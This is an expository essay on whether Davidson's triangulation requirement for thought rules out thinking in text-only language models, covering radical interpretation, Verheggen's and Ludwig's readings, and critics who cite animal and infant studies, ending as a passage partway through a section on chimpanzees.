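# Davidson's triangulation requirement for thought, applied to language models

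## The question and the terms it needs

Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher of language and mind, held that a creature can have thoughts only if it has communicated with another about a world to which both respond. He called this triangulation, borrowing the word from surveyors, who fix the position of a landmark by taking a line to it from each of two known points. He concluded that animals without language do not think. A dog has no language, but it shares our surroundings and responds to doorbells and squirrels that we also perceive. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can present the opposite case. A text-only model, meaning a language model whose training and input consist of text, with no images, sensors or tools, has our language but perceives no surroundings. If Davidson was right, the dog does not think, but it is unclear what to say about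 the model.

### Having a belief and seeming to have one

Davidson used "thought" to mean propositional thought, a state such as a belief or desire whose content can be stated in a "that" clause and can be true or false, or fulfilled or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Donald Davidson* gives the example of eggplant for dinner. Someone who believes that there is eggplant for dinner holds a proposition true, and someone who desires that there be eggplant for dinner wants the same proposition to be true. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes because a person can take different attitudes toward the same proposition. People constantly rely on these attitudes in dealing with one another. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party. Anyone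 who knows this will predict that he stays away.

Davidson denied that animals have beliefs, desires and other attitudes of this family, but he did not deny that they have cognitive capacities, as Roskies (2015) points out in *Davidson on Believers*. A dog can tell its owner from a stranger and learn the way home, but for Davidson, telling things apart falls short of judging *that* something is so. A judgment can be mistaken, and he thought that a creature capable of judgment must have some grasp of that possibility. He also thought that a creature cannot have one belief without having many others. Someone who wonders whether the thing in the grass is a snake must already believe a good deal about snakes, for instance that they are animals and have no feet.

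The computer scientist John McCarthy required much less for belief. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considered a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise does nothing. He credited it with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, that it is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about anything else, including its own beliefs. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat. He defended it anyway, partly as a provocation, arguing that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The vocabulary can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he could ask which of two thermostats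 had a false belief, though neither did and the cause was a stuck valve.

McCarthy also made a concession that matters more for language models than the three beliefs he attributed to the thermostat. He wrote that the internal structure of "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's, so there is no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept of "too cold". This is the difference between having a belief and behaving in a way that others can usefully describe as if one had it. Such a description is good when it helps an observer predict or mend a system. Davidson thought that having a belief also requires being able to recognize that one was wrong. A thermostat with a warm lamp beside it will leave the room cold, which we would call a mistake, but nothing in its operation amounts to recognizing the mistake. Davidson also held that nothing can have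 beliefs unless it has far more than three.

Programmers routinely say that a language model "thinks" a file is in another folder, and they correct it accordingly. The success of this practice does not show that the model believes anything, though some philosophers hold that it comes close. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a survey of the field, describes a view on which ascribing beliefs to a model is warranted if doing so best explains its coherent and seemingly rational use of language, with no need to inspect its internal workings. Davidson had some sympathy with this view, because he took thoughts to be, by their nature, states that an interpreter can identify from the outside. He would disagree about how much the interpreter has to be able to observe.

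### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Radical interpretation is Davidson's name for working out a stranger's meanings and beliefs together, with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of what the stranger believes. The standard example comes from his teacher, W. V. O. Quine. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter records that the speaker held "Gavagai!" true on Saturday at noon and that a rabbit was visible to him at the time. After enough observations of this kind, she generalises that speakers of this language hold the sentence true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She then treats the generalisation as evidence about meaning, namely that the sentence *is* true, for a given speaker at a given time, if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker at that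 time.

The step from "holds true" to "is true" is difficult because which sentences a speaker holds true depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Suppose he says "Gavagai!" when a cat moves in the long grass. The word may cover any small furry animal, or he may have mistaken the cat for a rabbit. The interpreter therefore has to work out meanings and beliefs together. She guesses at both and uses each to correct the other as she hears more utterances, until her account of both is stable. Even then, Davidson expected more than one theory to fit the evidence equally well, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature.

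The interpreter can start because of the principle of charity, the assumption that the speaker is mostly consistent and, in plain cases, believes what she would believe in his place. When a rabbit is in full view at noon, she assumes that he believes there is a rabbit, and with that belief provisionally fixed she can propose a meaning for his words. The name is somewhat misleading, since the principle has nothing to do with kindness. If she could find no consistency in what he said and did, she would have nothing to interpret. Charity also allows for error. If he says "Gavagai!" of a cat once, at dusk, and never again, the charitable reading is that he misjudged what he saw.

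All of this assumes that speaker and interpreter can both see the rabbit. This mattered to Davidson for more than the interpreter's convenience, because he accepted semantic externalism, the view that what words and thoughts mean depends partly on what in the world has caused their use. He held that in the most basic cases, a belief is about whatever causes it. In his most famous illustration, lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson's body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, "Swampman", behaves just as Davidson did. Davidson denied that it would have thoughts or mean anything by its words, because it has no history of contact with the things those words appear to be about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the example caused so much confusion that he came to regret using it. But it shows that, on his view, two speakers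 could match word for word while only one of them was thinking.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that turn an input into an output. Millière and Buckner divide its training into two stages. In pretraining, the network receives text and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Given "To be or not to", it should assign most of the probability to "be". An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This process repeats over text and code, nearly all of it written by humans, that often totals trillions of words. The resulting model is good at continuing text plausibly but poor at following instructions.

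The second stage makes the model usable. Developers first train it on sample requests paired with good answers, which teaches it the format of a conversation. They then use feedback training, in which people or automatic checks score the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to score higher. Millière and Buckner describe a version in which people rank alternative answers and the adjustment favours helpful, honest and harmless ones.

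A model that learned only by predicting text might have acquired other abilities because they helped with the prediction. Finding out whether it did requires studying the trained model, because the training method doesn't settle the question either way. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next token. That argument leaves out the second stage, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does.

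Most systems in use in 2026 work with more than text. They accept images, use tools such as web search, run the programs they write, and work for hours on a single task, changing course when a step fails. The text-only model is now a special case, but it remains the clearest test. A photograph or a program that crashes puts a system in touch with something other than what people have written, which makes it hard to tell which part of the system's success is due to language alone. A text-only model can be connected to squirrels only through people's words about squirrels. If that connection is enough, the richer systems have it too. Otherwise, one can ask which of the additions makes the difference.

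### Meaningful output and a thinking system

Whether a language model's outputs mean anything and whether the model thinks are separate questions that can have different answers, though discussions often conflate them. A recorded announcement that the Leeds train is late has a meaning and can be true or false, but nobody thinks the loudspeaker has beliefs about trains.

Millière and Buckner report a sharp split over meaning in language models. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because its training data lacks the link between words and the world. Others answer that a model's words can inherit meaning from how other speakers have used them. People also rely on inherited meaning. Someone who knows almost nothing about an ancient philosopher except his name still refers to him when she uses it, because the name reached her through a chain of speakers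 that leads back to him. But a defender of inherited meaning need not think that the model has a mind. Borg, for example, accepts that a model's sentences get content this way and denies that the model has "original intentionality", a capacity to be directed at things that does not derive from someone else's.

The two questions are connected when a model coins a name, because the case for meaningful output can then depend on a claim about the model's mind. A model can name something it has just made, such as part of a picture built out of keyboard characters, and no earlier speakers have given that name a meaning. Lederman and Mahowald otherwise treat models as a cultural technology that passes on human meaning, but they suggest that a model may need intentions of its own to coin a name, and that we can credit it with them if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour.

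Davidson's requirement concerns the history a creature must have in order to have beliefs at all, and producing meaningful sentences does not show that a creature has that history. The disagreement about language models is largely over whether a world known only through words can count as a shared world, and whether a model grasps that a belief can be false.

There are four positions on whether the requirement rules out thought in language models. The first is that models fail the requirement because they have no history of responding to the things their words are about alongside someone else who responds to them too. The second is that human text supplies the social setting, since it records people responding to a common world and to each other, and a model trained on it inherits the results. The third is that models meet the requirement through feedback training, conversation and joint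 tasks, in which they and people respond to each other directly. The fourth is that thought does not need triangulation. Roskies lends support to this position by arguing that Davidson gave no sufficient reason to deny propositional attitudes to creatures without language.

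## Davidson's triangulation argument, step by step

Davidson never set out the whole argument in one place. It began as an analogy in "Rational Animals" (1982), and he developed it in "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), "The Second Person" (1992) and several other pieces. He reprinted the three named here in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). Readers still disagree about how the parts fit together. The philosopher Claudine Verheggen gives the most orderly version, in thirteen steps, in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller* (2020). She defends the argument and acknowledges that she sometimes goes beyond what Davidson wrote.

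### The surveyor and the lone thinker

Suppose a surveyor takes a bearing on a church tower from each end of a line 100 metres long. If the tower lies at 45 degrees to the line from both ends, it is 50 metres from the line. A bearing from one end alone gives her a direction but no distance.

In "Rational Animals", Davidson imagined being bolted to the earth and so unable to take a second bearing on anything. He might still deal successfully with the objects around him, but he could give no content to the question of where they were. Davidson suggested that a creature without company is in a similar position with respect to truth, because it has one view of things and nothing to compare it with. A second creature provides another view, and language is the baseline between the two. He acknowledged that this analogy was a substitute for a proof. He had argued that having beliefs requires the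 concept of belief, but he admitted that he did not know how to show the next step he needed, that only communication could provide that concept.

In *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011), Kirk Ludwig, one of the argument's main critics, distinguishes two purposes for which Davidson used triangulation. One is to explain how a creature can have the concept of objectivity, the understanding that things can differ from how one takes them to be. The surveying analogy serves this purpose. The other, which appears in the essays of the early 1990s, is to determine which of its many causes a thought is about. Here triangulation is more than an analogy, because two creatures actually respond to the same thing and to each other. What they both respond to is what their thoughts, if they have any, are about.

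Ludwig treats these as separate arguments and rejects both. Verheggen replies that a speaker can fix what her words are about only if she has the concept of objectivity, and that she can have that concept only through the kind of exchange that also fixes what her words are about. If Verheggen is right, no creature, human or not, could first acquire words with definite meanings from one source and then a grasp of error from another.

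### How far away is the cause?

An adult and a small child are in a yard when the neighbour's brown terrier trots in. The child says "dog". She has done this several times before, and each time the adult smiled and repeated the word. It seems obvious that her word is about the dog, but it is hard to say what makes this so.

Verheggen begins with a form of semantic externalism, taken from Davidson, on which the causes that matter to a word's meaning are the typical ones. This leaves room for mistakes and for talk about absent things. The child can call a cat "dog", or say "dog" at bedtime with no animal in sight, without changing what the word means. So to find out what she means by "dog", we should look for what typically causes her to say it.

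But the speaker's word has many causes. Just before she speaks, there is activity in her visual system. Before that, light travels across the yard from the terrier's coat to her retinas. Earlier causes include the neighbour who left the gate open, the terrier's parents and the big bang. Verheggen's "distance problem" is the question of which of these causes the word is about.

If reliability alone determined what a child is talking about when she says "dog", she would be talking about her retinas. In "The Second Person", Davidson pointed out that the further a cause is from the perceiver, the more can go wrong in between. The right pattern of light on the child's retinas would make her say "dog" even in an empty yard, whereas a dog hidden behind the shed would not prompt the word.

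Nobody says this, Davidson explains, because we observe dogs too. Three patterns of similarity are involved: the child finds dogs similar, we find dogs similar, and we find her utterances of "dog" similar. We do not normally observe what happens on other people's retinas, and even if we did, we would probably struggle to say what the retinal patterns had in common, except that dogs produce them. We can therefore draw one line from the child towards what prompts her word and another from us towards what prompts ours, and the lines meet at the dog.

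Davidson thought that without a second creature, there would be no fact about which particular thing the child is responding to. He therefore insisted that the problem is not one of evidence. He wrote that the world has no size from the point of view of a creature entirely on its own.

A second creature can help even if neither of the two can speak. In *Externalisms*, Davidson described two lionesses trying to corner a gazelle. Each watches the gazelle and how the other lioness reacts when the gazelle changes direction. Verheggen uses this as her example of primitive triangulation, in which creatures without language or thought respond simultaneously to a common cause and to each other. The adult and child could have done something similar in the yard before the child knew any words, each looking at the terrier and then at the other's face.

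The adult's presence rules out every candidate cause between the terrier and the child's voice, because he does not share her brain activity, her retinal stimulation or the particular light that reaches her eyes. The terrier is the nearest thing they are both responding to. His presence does not rule out causes further back, such as the terrier's parents, and this is part of Ludwig's objection that a second creature does not help.

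Triangulation requires more than two creatures looking the same way. Davidson saw little significance in birds adjusting to their neighbours as they fly in formation, but thought something important changes when a creature connects another's response with a feature of the world. His example was monkeys that have different calls for eagles, snakes and lions. A monkey that hears the snake call reacts appropriately to snakes, even if it has not seen one. It now has two ways of detecting a snake, its own eyes and the other monkey's call, and one can indicate a snake when the other does not. Davidson nevertheless denied that the monkeys think. He regarded this primitive triangulation as necessary for thought but not sufficient.

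Verheggen (2017) herself doubts that the distance problem is real. In *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, she holds that we can correctly describe a creature as reacting to things around it even if it has never triangulated with anyone. If a lone animal can respond to gazelles and not merely to its own nerve endings, the distance problem gives us no reason to deny that it thinks, and the argument has to rest on the aspect problem.

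### Dog, animal or brown thing

Suppose the child's word is about something in the yard. The terrier is a dog, an animal, a pet, a furry thing, a brown thing and a thing that moves. It has all of these features each time it trots in. The aspect problem is the question of which of them her word picks out.

More examples rule out some possible meanings of the child's word, but they always leave more than one. If she also says "dog" when a black poodle comes by, her word does not mean "brown thing". But the poodle is also an animal, a pet and a furry thing, and it belongs to odder classes too, such as things that are either dogs or foxes. As Davidson put it, any set of causes will have "endless properties in common".

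The adult might try to help by saying that a dog is a kind of animal. This works only if the child's word "animal" already has a definite meaning, and the same question arises about that word. Verheggen uses "table" and "piece of furniture" to make the point that once some words have fixed causes, we can use them to fix others, but that does not explain how any of them became fixed. A mental picture in the child's head does not help either. A picture of a terrier is equally a picture of an animal, or of something brown, so someone would still have to take it one way rather than another.

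Adding more people does not solve the problem if all they do is respond alike. If everyone on a street says "dog" whenever the child does, their agreement leaves open whether the word covers only dogs or both dogs and foxes. Davidson compared such a crowd to a field of sunflowers, which all turn to face the sun together but follow no rule, because they have no concepts to misapply.

The difficulty is clearest when a response looks like a mistake. A fox crosses the yard and the child says "dog". She may mean what we mean by the word and have mistaken the fox for a dog, or her word may cover foxes as well, in which case she is right. Everything she has said up to now fits both descriptions. Davidson made the same point with real and fake cows. A disposition is enough for a creature to react only to cows, and a slightly different one is enough for it to react to cows and fakes alike. Neither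 disposition amounts to thinking that a fake cow is a cow, which requires the concept of a cow. Davidson wanted to know what having the concept adds to the disposition.

### Why the speaker must tell right from wrong herself

Verheggen answers that the child herself must sort the causes of her word into those that count as the same and those that do not, because the world alone does not determine which are which. If she means dog by "dog", she treats the terrier and the poodle as alike in the way that matters and the fox as different.

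But the child cannot sort them just as she pleases. If whatever seems similar to her is similar, she can never be wrong, and it means nothing to call her right. A word has meaning only if it applies correctly to some things and incorrectly to others, whatever its user thinks on a particular occasion. The child must therefore be able to distinguish what seems to her to be another dog from what is another dog, which requires the concept of objectivity. Verheggen adds that this dependence is conceptual, and does not claim that children first master the concept and then use it to learn words.

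Verheggen argues that a speaker must herself be able to tell correct from incorrect uses of her words, because otherwise we cannot really distinguish her from an automaton. On this view, the adult cannot make the distinction on the child's behalf, even though he knows a dog from a fox and can classify her "dog" as a mistake. Verheggen once considered whether someone with the concept of objectivity could fix the meanings of another person's words in this way, but she came to reject the idea.

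Davidson also did not believe that correction by others would be enough. A teacher can reward a learner for some answers and punish her for others until her answers match his. But in *Externalisms* Davidson argued that fear of punishment alone cannot teach her that an answer was wrong in any sense beyond other people disliking it. He thought a learner who grasped error would show it by sometimes changing her mind because the new view better fits what she has since observed, rather than because her old view differed from other people's.

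### Alone in the yard

The next question is how anyone comes to have the concept of objectivity. Verheggen argues by reductio that a creature that has been alone all its life could not have it. She grants her opponent's assumption that such a creature has thoughts, then derives a contradiction from it.

Suppose such a creature makes a certain sound on Monday when it sees the terrier in the yard. On Tuesday it makes the same sound at a fox, and on Wednesday it looks at the fox again and keeps silent. In a sense it has disagreed with itself. Tuesday's response was a mistake if the sound applies only to dogs, and Wednesday's was a mistake if it applies to foxes too. Only the creature can decide which, and it will decide on whatever seems right to it at the time. So for this creature there is no difference between seeming right and being right. Its responses therefore have no correctness conditions,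 which means that it has no thoughts, contrary to the assumption. Having a pet would not help, because, as Verheggen observes, someone who "settled a dispute" with a creature that lacks language would still be settling it alone.

One could reply that the fox has its own shape and smell whether or not anyone else is there, so the creature can take a closer look. Verheggen's best answer would be that the creature learns more about the animal by looking closer, but does not learn what an animal must be like for the sound to apply. That answer is persuasive only if the creature could not have settled for itself, at some earlier time, what the sound applies to. The argument is most open to challenge on this point.

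### Settling it together

Later, when the child can talk a little, the child and the adult see something move beside the shed at dusk. The child says "dog" and the adult says "no, a fox". They walk closer and see a narrow muzzle and a thick tail with a white tip, and the child says "fox". The adult knew more about animals, but his saying so did not make it a fox. If it had turned out to be a neighbour's spitz, he would have had to admit that the child was right.

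This is linguistic triangulation. The two speakers can disagree about something they are both responding to, and they can resolve the disagreement in a way that, as Verheggen puts it, does not depend on the mere say of either. That gives each of them the idea of different perspectives on a single world. The child can now think that her first view of the animal was mistaken.

They can do this only because they agree about a great deal else, including what each of them means by "tail". They do not have to use the same words, but each must be able to interpret the other. Davidson thought that a Sherpa speaker and an English speaker could understand each other perfectly well while each kept to their own language, and the adult in the yard might just as easily say "chien". His view therefore differs from the more familiar idea that speaking correctly means speaking as one's community does.

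A sceptic could object that this merely replaces one person's say-so with two people's, since the adult and the child have settled between them what "dog" covers. Verheggen accepts that they have, but denies that the result is arbitrary, because they settle only what a thing must be like to count as a dog, not whether the thing beside the shed is like that. Davidson made a related point in "The Emergence of Thought", where he wrote that other people may be wrong and that consensus does not define truth, but creates a setting in which the idea of truth can apply.

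Davidson then argues that only someone who has triangulated linguistically can have the concept of objectivity, and that nobody can have thoughts without that concept. He concludes that thought requires language and that both are social.

### What the argument leaves unexplained

Davidson said much less about how the child gets from making sounds to making judgments. In *Externalisms* he described the earliest stage as simple conditioning, in which the child learns to associate a sound with a sight. She cannot yet doubt whether the word applies. Whatever the adult first points to when teaching her "dog" counts as a dog for her, even if he has made a mistake. If he had pointed at foxes, she would mean foxes by the word, and we would misunderstand her if we took her to mean dogs. Doubt becomes possible later, when her use of the word can differ from the adult's and she can recognise that it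 does. Davidson thought we probably cannot say how this recognition comes about.

Davidson said that language turns primitive triangulation into thought, but he called this answer unhelpful because anything with a language already thinks. Verheggen agrees that the account is circular, but she does not regard the circle as vicious, since neither she nor Davidson was trying to explain thought in terms of anything simpler. The argument provides only necessary conditions for thought. If it is sound, a system that fails one of them does not think, but appearing to meet them all does not prove that a system thinks.

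### A history of conversation

Verheggen's version of the argument requires actual interaction, which makes a large difference when the candidate for thought is a machine. It is not enough that someone *could* interpret the creature if they came across it.

Verheggen and Ludwig disagree about Robin, a man who has never had any company but whose sounds anyone could easily interpret as English. Ludwig is willing to credit Robin with language and thought. Verheggen replies that the example assumes what it ought to explain, because it describes someone who does just what we do without showing what made this possible. She also denies that an onlooker could interpret him. Unless we talk to Robin, she argues, we cannot solve the aspect problem, so we cannot tell whether his "dog" includes foxes.

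This affects how we should understand radical interpretation. Some scholars believe Davidson first held that a speaker need only be interpretable, and later changed his mind. That view would be natural if the interpreter of "Gavagai!" only had to observe the speaker. Verheggen argues that his view was continuous. She cites his remark that radical interpretation is itself an instance of triangulation, which would make the interpreter a participant from the start.

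Ludwig has a strong counterargument, which is that having a concept means being able to apply it in the right circumstances. When we check which concepts someone has, we look at what they can do now, not how they came to be able to do it. Language models make this disagreement pressing because people easily interpret their sentences. A model's fluency is strong evidence that it thinks if being interpretable is enough for thought. But if Verheggen is right, fluency can't settle the matter, because Robin is fluent too. We would need to know whether the model has the right kind of history, as Davidson thought we would with Swampman.

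The other detail favours the machine, because Verheggen does not require a speaker to have triangulated on everything she can talk about. Someone can mean table by "table" without ever having encountered a table in another person's company, as long as triangulation has fixed the meanings of some of her other words. The child in the yard can learn "walrus" from a description of a large sea animal with tusks. Verheggen does say that a speaker must have taken part in many triangulating exchanges, but she gives no minimum number.

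So a text-only model's lack of contact with dogs does not show that it means nothing by "dog". A critic has to make the broader claim that none of its words has the required history, and a defender has to find that history for some of them. How strict the requirement is depends partly on Davidson's statement, quoted by Verheggen, that a person must have a causal history that "traces back, directly or indirectly, to triangular experiences". The word "indirectly" leaves some room for a history that passes through other people, but Davidson was speaking of the history of the thinker, not only that of the words.

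### The four conditions

Verheggen's thirteen steps can be reduced to four things a creature must have done or be able to do to think. Primitive triangulation involves only the first two, while linguistic triangulation involves all four. The creature must actually have interacted with others in this way, but only with some of its words.

1. *Common causes.* The creature has responded to things in the world to which at least one other creature was also responding.
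2. *Mutual response.* Each of them has responded to the other's responses to those things, as well as to the things themselves.
3. *Disagreement settled by the object.* They can disagree in language about something to which they are both responding, and what settles the disagreement is how that thing is, not the say-so of either.
4. *Its own grasp of error.* The creature itself distinguishes how things are from how it takes them to be. It is not enough that others can tell when it is wrong.

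## Why Davidson denies thought to animals, and what his critics reply

Davidson denied thought to animals before he worked out how triangulation fixes what a thought is about. By the time he wrote "Rational Animals", he had given at least ten talks titled "Why Animals Can't Think". He admitted that the title was tendentious, because he had argued only that creatures without language cannot think. He also believed that only humans have language, but his argument did not establish this. He saw no reason to be less kind to creatures that do not think.

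### The dog at the wrong tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog misses this, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Anyone watching from a window would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost surely be right.

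Davidson asked what exactly the dog is supposed to believe. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, because she may not know which tree is oldest. It is hard even to make sense of asking whether the dog believes one but not the other. Davidson thought that even if we say only that the dog believes, *of* that tree, that the cat is in it, the dog must still pick out the tree in some way of its own. If the dog thinks of the oak as a tree, it needs many general beliefs about trees, just as someone who wonders about a snake needs beliefs about snakes.

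Davidson argued for this step at some length, but he did not think it proved that thought requires language, only that it suggested there probably can't be much thought without it. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, doubts that it supports even that. If beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, it doesn't follow that belief needs language unless nothing else could have a definite content, and Davidson gave no argument for that. She also asks whether all human beliefs are as definite as the argument requires.

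Hans-Johann Glock accepted more of the argument. In *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts* (2000), he agreed that thoughts come in networks and that language greatly extends what a creature can think. But he held that animals can have simple thoughts, those they can display in their behavior. On this view, the dog's network can be much smaller than ours. The dog has no beliefs about the age of trees because nothing he does depends on their age, but he treats the oak as something that cats can climb and he can't. That falls well short of our concept of a tree, but it is unclear why he would need our concept to have a belief about the thing in front of him.

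Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, suggests that Davidson never meant to deny that animals think. She reads him as a sceptic who held that we can never confirm that they do. This reading fits his questions about the oak, which concern what we could have grounds to say, but it does not fit "The Emergence of Thought", where he wrote that dogs "do not have beliefs". Nor does it fit his insistence that more evidence would not settle what a lone creature is responding to.

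### When the explanation works

The obvious reply to Davidson is that we successfully explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Davidson agreed that this works and that we often have no better method. But he compared it to someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles supposing that one of them wants to destroy an aeroplane. This person might have good grounds but would be wrong. Davidson knew better because he knew that people who wanted to destroy the aeroplane had built the missile to move as it does.

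Davidson acknowledged that we have no such explanation for the dog, and that many animals are far closer to us than missiles are in the range of what they do. But he argued that explaining behaviour by beliefs brings in a whole pattern of logically connected attitudes, and that animal behaviour is not subtle enough to need it. Roskies replies that evidence can be good without being conclusive. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, although some people with rashes do not have the disease and some people with the disease have no rash. Sensible, predictable behaviour could likewise be evidence of belief. Such evidence can mislead us, as it does with the missile, but that is no reason to ignore it where we have no rival explanation.

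### The coin in the pocket

Davidson's main argument is that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and can have that concept only if it has language. He put the word "argument" in quotation marks and said that the argument was open to challenge at several points.

Davidson approached the question through Donald Weiss's example of Arthur, a "superdog" who hatches alone on Earth while we watch through one-way mirrors. Arthur heats a shiny metal and finds that he still cannot hammer it flat. He paces about, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson thought that Weiss's description begged the question, but he agreed that surprise was the right thing to look for, because if Arthur is really surprised, then he thinks.

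Davidson gives the example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. A creature without beliefs could be startled, but it could not be surprised. To be surprised, the man must do more than stop believing that he has a coin. He must be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes. This requires a belief about a belief, namely that his earlier belief was false.

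Davidson argued for this much, but he then claimed, with very little argument, that any creature with the stock of beliefs needed to have any belief at all must be liable to surprises of this kind. A critic can reply that an animal might replace one belief with another whenever its surroundings changed, without ever registering that the old one had been false. Davidson would say that the states it replaces are not beliefs, but that is the point in dispute.

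The rest of the argument connects the concept of belief with language. Anyone who has the concept of belief also has the concept of objectivity, since beliefs can be true or false. Davidson argued that people who talk to each other have the concept of objectivity because, to disagree, they must be thinking about the same thing in a world they take themselves to share. He admitted he could not show that a creature could acquire this concept only through language. *Communication and Rational Responsiveness* (2007) identifies this premise as controversial, along with the premise that thought requires the concept of objectivity. "Rational Animals" does not prove either premise, and Davidson's later work on triangulation, together with Verheggen's reconstruction of it, is largely an attempt to support them.

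### What animals can do without thinking

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, acknowledged that animals can do a great deal. One essay begins with the fly, whose hind wings have evolved into small gyroscopes that keep it stable in flight. Its eyes appear to send signals directly to these organs, which control the wing muscles, letting the fly dodge a swatter. Davidson admired the fly but saw no need to credit it with thought. He also accepted that animals learn tricks and generalise from old cases to new ones.

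He denied that any of this amounts to having concepts. Trainers can teach an octopus to respond differently to the letters V and W. If they train it to go to the W and it later goes to the V, they will call this a mistake and may withhold a reward, but the octopus has only done something they did not intend. Its choice is wrong according to the trainers' classification. To have concepts, the octopus would need to be able to recognise the error itself. Davidson said the same of an earthworm that eats poison. He added that if telling things apart were enough for having concepts, we would have to credit sunflowers with the concepts of day and night.

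Davidson also granted primitive triangulation to animals, including the monkeys with different alarm calls. In one of his later examples, two creatures in view of each other hide behind trees whenever they see a lion, and each comes to treat the other's hiding as a sign of a lion. One day, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as it normally reacts to a gazelle. Their reactions no longer match, and one has got the animal wrong. Davidson thought that the idea of error could arise in such conditions, but that they did not supply it. His critics think that some animals and infants already have that idea.

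### Surprise without words

In an experiment published in 1928, Otto Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him put a piece of banana under a cup. He then secretly replaced the banana with lettuce, which the monkey would normally eat. When the monkey lifted the cup, it left the lettuce, looked in and around the cup, and sometimes shrieked at the people present. It behaved as if something particular ought to have been there, which is more than being startled.

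Roskies relies on similar work with infants. Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants saw either one toy or two, and they looked longer when there was only one. Other researchers have obtained comparable results with monkeys. Roskies thinks this refutes Davidson by his own criterion, because he made surprise the mark of having the concept of belief, and these infants and monkeys are surprised although they have no language. She suggests that the infant could compare an image of what is behind the screen with what it now sees, and go with what it sees. She says that doing this is in essence recognising that beliefs can fail to match the world.

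This argument is too quick, because a creature could detect a mismatch and update its picture of the world without any idea that the old picture had been false. A thermostat also compares one value with another and acts on the difference. Looking time measures only the mismatch. Tinklepaugh's monkey is a better case, because it went on searching for what it had expected, but it could also have been searching because it had not yet given up the expectation.

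On this defence, surprise counts only when it includes the thought "I was wrong", so an observer cannot use surprise to find out whether a speechless creature has such thoughts. Davidson had seemed to offer a test that did not depend on language, but it is hard to see what an animal could do in practice to pass it.

### Infants and degrees of thought

Infants are a harder case for Davidson than dogs, because they do become thinkers. Roskies argues that his phrase "the concept of belief" has to cover too much. Developmental psychologists usually credit a child with the concept when she can pass a false-belief test. In the test, someone puts an object in one place, doesn't see it moved, and comes back to look for it, and the child has to say or show where the person will look. Children pass the standard versions at about four. But a child of two or three can say "I think the ball is under the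 bed", and nobody seriously doubts that she has beliefs. So if the concept arrives at four, belief does not require it.

Some researchers think children acquire the concept of belief much earlier. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) had fifteen-month-olds watch an actor who had not seen a toy being moved from one box to another. The infants looked longer if she then reached into the box where the toy really was, as though they had expected her to act on her mistaken belief. Other laboratories have had mixed success repeating such results, but if the finding is right, the concept needs hardly any language. Roskies concludes that Davidson's argument seems plausible only because we read "concept of belief" in two ways. The argument depends on a single concept that is necessary for belief and also requires language. But the concept plausibly necessary for belief is a weaker one, a bare grasp that things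 may not be as one takes them to be, while a stronger one plausibly requires language.

Davidson said little that answers this directly, but he did discuss infants. He thought that a mouse with the right vocal cords could be trained to say "cheese" without understanding the word, and that a child's first words are like this. There are intermediate stages between the mouse and the adult, but he doubted that we have any vocabulary for describing them, since our words describe either bodies or fully formed minds. He also wrote that there is "a continuum of cases", with little point in deciding just where thought begins.

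So infants refute only a crude version of his view, on which a child begins to think overnight. But conceding that thought develops gradually weakens his case against animal thought. In "Rational Animals" he had described a dramatic difference between having some propositional attitudes and having none. If a two-year-old with a few dozen concepts can be part of the way there, it is not obvious why an ape could not be, even if it never goes any further. Davidson's best reply would be that the child has begun to talk with others and the ape has not, but this reply depends on the premise he could not prove.

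It also brings him close to Glock, who thinks that our vocabulary for belief is always somewhat too rich for the animals we apply it to. Davidson said much the same, but inferred that animals have no thoughts. Glock infers that they have simple thoughts which we describe clumsily. Couto reports that Glock believed Davidson's own reflections pointed towards an intermediate position of this kind.

### Watching someone make a mistake

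Hare and colleagues (2000) found that subordinate chimpanzees tend to go for food that a dominant chimpanzee cannot see. Roskies (2015) takes this to show that animals attribute some contentful states to others. The evidence at the time suggested that apes could distinguish knowledge from ignorance but could not represent another's mistake.

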